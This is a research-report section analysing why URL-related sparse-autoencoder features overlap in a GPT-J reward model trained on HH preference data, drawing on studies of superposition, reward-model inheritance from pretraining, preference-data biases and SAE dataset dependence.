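They built about 1.6 million training samples from Wikipedia text. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records which of 10,000 common words appear there, ignoring order. An autoencoder compresses these 10,000 zeros and ones into m numbers and then tries to rebuild them. It stands in for the language model, not for an SAE. Its advantage is that the true features are known, because they are the words. Each word i has a vector wᵢ, and the autoencoder rebuilds the word's entry as

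f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ ( wᵢ · wⱼ ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the other words. The sum is the interference. It helps if the words that overlap with word i are usually present when word i is.

Suppose two words always occur together and the autoencoder has only one dimension for them. It can give both the vector 0.71, which makes their squared lengths and their dot product 0.5. When both words are present, each gets 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from the other, for the correct total of 1. Storing them separately would take two dimensions and twice the total squared weight. But if one word occurs alone, the autoencoder rebuilds both at 0.5. A negative bias can remove the false signal, but it also weakens the true one.

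Prieto and colleagues found this compromise in the trained autoencoder. It reconstructed "Christmas" at only about 0.2 when the word appeared alone. Words such as "December" and "Day" raised this value towards 1, and the interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". In samples with "December" but no "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal. "Beatles" depended even more on context, as the autoencoder barely reconstructed it alone but explained more than half of its variance in real passages.

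Weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours sharing directions between words. The squared weights of 10,000 words add up to about 10,000 if each word needs its own direction of about length one, but only to m if the autoencoder keeps just the m main patterns of co-occurrence. In maps of the word vectors, related words formed clear clusters when m was 200. The clusters had weakened by m = 800 and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

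The months of the year formed a circle, as they do in real language models. A principal component analysis of the raw word counts showed that this circle was in the data before any training, because January occurs with February and December more often than with August. In this autoencoder, the network formed the circle by arranging twelve separate features by co-occurrence, whereas Engels and colleagues treat such circles as single two-dimensional features. All twelve features overlapped, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. A model can therefore have twelve distinct features that overlap, and the same could be true of URLs.

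The cosines depend on the number of available dimensions as well as on co-occurrence. As m grew, the months became nearly perpendicular, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped. In a small test with twelve artificial features correlated in a circle, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle with up to five dimensions, in opposite pairs with six, and all perpendicular to one another with twelve. If GPT-J works in the same way, it should give common URL pieces directions that overlap less than those of rare ones.

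There is little evidence from language models. Prieto and colleagues repeated the main results on OpenWebText, where the days of the week formed a circle, and trained a two-layer transformer that also had clusters and a circle of months. But they trained the transformer to list the words that had appeared so far rather than to predict the next word. For large models, they rely on the resemblance between these structures and ones that others have found. Shi and colleagues use the same definition of superposition in their survey, under which features must overlap and still be recoverable, but this doesn't show that co-occurrence arranges the features in GPT-J.

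### Do URL pieces occur together in the relevant sense?

URLs seem to fit this account well. "https" is almost always next to "://", and ".com" often follows closely. Since ".com" also occurs in email addresses and company names, "https" and "://" should overlap more with each other than with ".com" if the account is right.

The argument from the Wikipedia experiment may not apply to GPT-J. In that experiment, one vector has to represent all the words in a passage, whereas GPT-J has a separate activation for each token. If one URL feature is on only at "://" and the other only at ".com", they are never on in the same activation, so neither can help to reconstruct the other. The argument works only if the activation at ".com" still contains information about the earlier "https://". It probably does, since this helps to predict what comes next, but the feature for an earlier "https://" may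 not be the one that Riggs found on the slashes.

The pretraining text could also produce the overlap in a way that avoids this problem. Prieto and colleagues point to older work on word embeddings, which found that methods such as word2vec in effect compress a table of how often words occur near each other. Two words with similar neighbours then get similar vectors even if they never occupy the same position. The pieces of a URL share many neighbours (each other, file names, slashes), so GPT-J could store them in similar directions. The networks in which Heap and colleagues trained only the token embeddings would help to test this explanation.

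Feature directions can also overlap because the model needs a particular quantity for a calculation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, showing it each pair of cities at most once. No two cities occurred together more often than others, but the network still learned a map because it needed coordinates. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when they kept only the coordinates in each city's vector, and to 22.4% when they removed the coordinates. URL features might likewise share a component that represents how likely the current text is to be part of a URL. Such a component would come from what the model has to compute, and co-occurrence counts might not predict it.

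### What a reward model inherits

The pretraining text can explain overlap in the reward model only if preference training leaves the directions learned in pretraining largely in place. Riggs assumed that most features come from pretraining but called this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. Later work suggests that pretraining influences the scores reward models give, but this is not direct evidence about their feature directions.

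*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

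The same difference was present before any reward training, in the probabilities that pretrained Llama and Gemma models assigned to the two groups of words. Beigi and colleagues recovered a reward from the log-ratio of a language model's probabilities before and after training. Christian and colleagues computed an implicit reward the same way, but with Gemma as the model before training and Llama as the model after it. After they weighted the ratio to ignore words that neither model would produce, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model. They then trained their own reward models on identical data and report that the difference was surprisingly durable.

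Capabilities also carry over from the base model to the reward model. For the benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on two sets of preference data. In mathematics, the base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better than 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama. The data had a visible effect in other areas, with one set giving better results on safety and the other on factual accuracy.

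These studies show that a base model has a lasting effect on rewards, but two networks can give similar scores with differently arranged features. The studies also raise the possibility that some of the URL penalty comes from GPT-J rather than HH. One could test this by training a different base model on HH and scoring the same made-up URLs.

### Preference pairs and the dislike of URLs

The commenter nostalgebraist searched the training split of HH for two strings and counted the pairs in which only one response contained the string:

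| String | Only in the chosen response | Only in the rejected response | Share rejected | Log-odds of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% | 1.55 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% | 0.33 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the rejected count divided by the chosen count. Differences in reward are also log-odds, so a reward model whose only information about two responses was which one contained "https://" would minimise its training loss by giving that response a reward 1.55 lower. The sampling error is about ±0.15 for URLs and ±0.20 for "I don't know" (95% intervals).

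So the penalty on URLs has an obvious source in the training data, where crowdworkers rejected responses with links almost five times as often as they preferred them. Anthropic's remark that crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead links is compatible with these counts, since 199 such choices are enough for someone reading the data to notice.

Ablating the feature for "I don't know" raised the reward of one response by 1.23, nearly four times the 0.33 estimated from the counts in the data. This ratio is not a reliable measure of how much the model exaggerates the bias. Riggs looked at the responses on which ablating a feature had the largest effect, so 1.23 is probably well above average. The feature is also weakly active on other words, and the reward model's differences may not be well calibrated. The 0.33 averages over helpfulness conversations, where admitting ignorance may lose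 votes, and conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, where it may win them. It also includes the effects of other differences between the responses, such as length. We have no comparable figure for URLs, because Riggs shows the effects of those ablations only in charts.

Confounding may be more serious for URLs. People may have rejected responses with URLs because the responses were evasive or off-topic, not because of the links. The reward model would learn to penalise URLs either way, because its training rewards any signal that predicts the choice. Searching for strings can't distinguish these explanations, and it finds only the strings that someone thinks to search for.

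### Features of the preference data itself

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) apply an SAE to the preference data without a reward model, so they don't have to choose strings in advance. They convert each response into a text embedding, a vector that summarises its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's in each pair. An SAE with 32 features, about four of them active per pair, then learns how responses typically differ. A language model describes each feature from five pairs on which the feature is strong, and the researchers keep only descriptions that predict the feature's values on new pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects which response is chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

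A reward model can learn the crowdworkers' preference about a feature only if the responses in some pairs differ in that feature. If both responses in every HH pair contained a URL, or neither did, a reward model could not learn from HH whether the crowdworkers preferred responses with URLs. The differences that occur depend on how the developers generated the responses.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. The last column here is the change in the probability of winning, in percentage points, when a response has the feature and its rival doesn't, compared with the reverse:

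| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH | Gives direct advice without asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| LMArena (votes by users of a public chatbot site) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment (responses written to differ in values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
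| PRISM (conversations about contentious topics) | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

The HH result for uncertainty agrees well with the string count. A change of −14 points means that a response with the feature wins 43% of the time and loses 57%, which is a log-odds penalty of about 0.28. The penalty for the exact phrase "I don't know" was 0.33. Riggs's feature therefore probably reflects a real and fairly general preference among the crowdworkers against uncertain answers. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from this preference to avoid uncertainty altogether, and they cite evidence that training on HH increases overconfidence.

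On the same scale, the URL penalty would be −65 points, larger than any effect in the table. But only about 0.7% of HH pairs differ in whether they contain "https://", so a dictionary of 32 features is unlikely to include one for it. A reward model trained on the whole dataset can still learn the penalty. This may be why Riggs's list of biases contains so many odd strings, while the list from the preference data resembles a description of human taste.

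The sustainability result shows how a misleading association can arise. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so a general dislike of environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model might still learn to penalise it in prompts where it is relevant. Something similar could have happened with URLs if most of the links in HH were unhelpful in context.

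Movva and colleagues acknowledge that all these effects are correlations. However, their relabelling experiment shows that the features identify pairs that matter for training. On LMArena, users tended to vote against refusals even when the other response was harmful. The researchers flipped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its accuracy elsewhere stayed within the margin of error. SAFER also used features to change labels, but it corrupted good ones.

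Predicting choices from the 32 features gave an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, so the features achieved only about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues found that a larger dictionary hardly improved the predictions and made the features more redundant. They don't report cosines between features, so we can't tell whether the redundant features also had similar directions. Still, the redundancy arose without any reward model, in a dictionary that was too large for the data.

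### From a shared penalty to a shared direction

The preference pairs explain why URL features lower the reward, but they are not enough on their own to explain why the features' directions overlap, since two features can lower the reward equally and still be perpendicular. The rest of this subsection is this report's own argument, which no published study has tested.

Consider what one training step does at the last layer. Let Δ be the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response. The gradient of the loss with respect to the rejected response's final activation is

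( 1 − σ(Δ) ) · w_r

and the gradient for the chosen response has the opposite sign. Training therefore shifts the activations of rejected responses against the reward direction and those of chosen responses along it. The shift is largest for pairs that the model gets wrong and almost zero for pairs with a large gap in the right direction. Since URLs occur in 940 rejected responses for every 199 chosen ones, whatever represents URLs at the end of a response would, on balance, acquire a component that points against w_r.

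If two directions each have a cosine of −a with the reward direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine with each other is a². The two repetition features have a cosine of 0.1428, which requires an a of about 0.38. To produce this, training would have to add a shared component of length 0.41 to each of two perpendicular directions of length one. That is conceivable, because Nadaf's direction for agreement had a cosine of 0.34 with the reward direction in Skywork-Reward. But a cosine of 0.8 would require an a of 0.89, and a feature so nearly opposite to the reward direction would represent little besides the penalty. If the URL features really have "very high" cosines, a shared penalty can't be the main reason.

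The features need not be "otherwise perpendicular", because training also changes the reward direction, w_r. It can lower the reward for URLs by turning w_r away from the existing URL directions without moving them. Two perpendicular features can then both have a cosine of −0.38 with w_r and remain perpendicular to each other. This is the smaller change for a network that already has the concept of a URL, because it affects only one vector.

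Only a large group of strongly aligned features has to overlap. If N features all have a cosine of −a with the reward direction, the average cosine between them must be at least

( N a² − 1 ) / ( N − 1 )

This follows from adding up the N directions. The sum has a component of length Na opposite to w_r, so its squared length is at least N²a². The squared length also equals N plus the sum of all the cosines between different features. With a at 0.38, up to seven features can be mutually perpendicular, but twenty must have an average cosine of at least 0.10. The five URL features that Riggs ablated together could therefore all carry a penalty of this size without overlapping.

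If preference training did move the features, liked and disliked features should overlap negatively. Neither co-occurrence in web text nor feature splitting predicts this, so it would be a distinctive sign. One can also subtract the shared reward component from an observed cosine c. If the two features have cosines a₁ and a₂ with w_r, the cosine between what remains of them is

( c − a₁a₂ ) / √( (1 − a₁²)(1 − a₂²) )

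Suppose two URL features have a cosine of 0.40 with each other, and each has a cosine of −0.30 with the reward direction. Removing the reward direction from both leaves a cosine of 0.31 / 0.91, or 0.34, so most of their overlap would come from something else.

At layer 12, the gradient of the reward replaces w_r, so the calculation would need the average gradient over many URL tokens. The more the gradient varies across those tokens, the weaker this explanation of the overlap becomes.

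### The SAE's training text

The text used to train an SAE can change how many features a concept gets. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one on 400 million tokens from the Pile and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 features and identical settings.

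The researchers compared how well the two SAEs represented refusal. They defined the refusal direction as the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones, and tried to rebuild it from the most relevant decoder vectors of each SAE. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than one feature from the chat SAE. The best chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, while the closest Pile feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. Removing the chat feature's direction from the model also suppressed refusals more effectively than removing the Pile feature's direction.

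This was hard to predict from ordinary quality scores. On chat text, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance in activations and the chat SAE explained 81%. The dataset also mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat text using the base model's activations reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the Pile using the chat model's activations.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE with 32,768 features to learn one for them. They cite a case in which adding synthetic text about bioweapons to the training mix gave an SAE more features on that topic. By the same logic, the many URL features in Brinkmann's dictionaries may partly reflect how common URLs are in web text. A dictionary trained on the same reward model using only HH conversations, where few responses contain a link, might have had one or two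 broad URL features. The model's own URL directions would be the same in both cases, but the training data would affect how finely the dictionary divides them, and therefore how many overlapping pairs someone could find.

This account is plausible for the number of URL features, but there is no direct evidence on their cosines because Kissane and colleagues did not measure them. They also trained only one SAE on each dataset, and an SAE can change a lot when only its random initialization changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same text, shared only 30% of their features. Some of the difference between the Pile and chat SAEs could therefore be due to chance, although a factor of more than 32 is hard to attribute to chance alone.

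The features may be less stable than the spaces they span, as in the earlier example of two SAEs that divide one circle differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites findings that these spaces are similar even across different language models.

### Separating the three datasets

Kissane and colleagues' design suggests how to extend the earlier proposal of comparing SAEs from the original GPT-J and the reward model. For each model, one would train some SAEs on web text and others on HH, with several random seeds for each combination. The possible causes predict different results:

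| Main cause of the overlap | Original GPT-J compared with the reward model | SAE trained on web text compared with HH |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Similar URL cosines | Similar space spanned by the URL features |
| Preference pairs | Higher URL cosines in the reward model, and negative cosines with liked features | Similar increase with either text |
| SAE's training text | Similar URL cosines when the text is the same | More URL features with web text |

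Another test would be to flip the labels of 370 of the 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contains "https://", so that URLs appear almost equally often in chosen and rejected responses. A reward model trained on the altered data should lose most of its URL penalty if that penalty comes from HH. If it did, but its URL features still overlapped as much as before, the preference pairs would explain the penalty but not the overlap.
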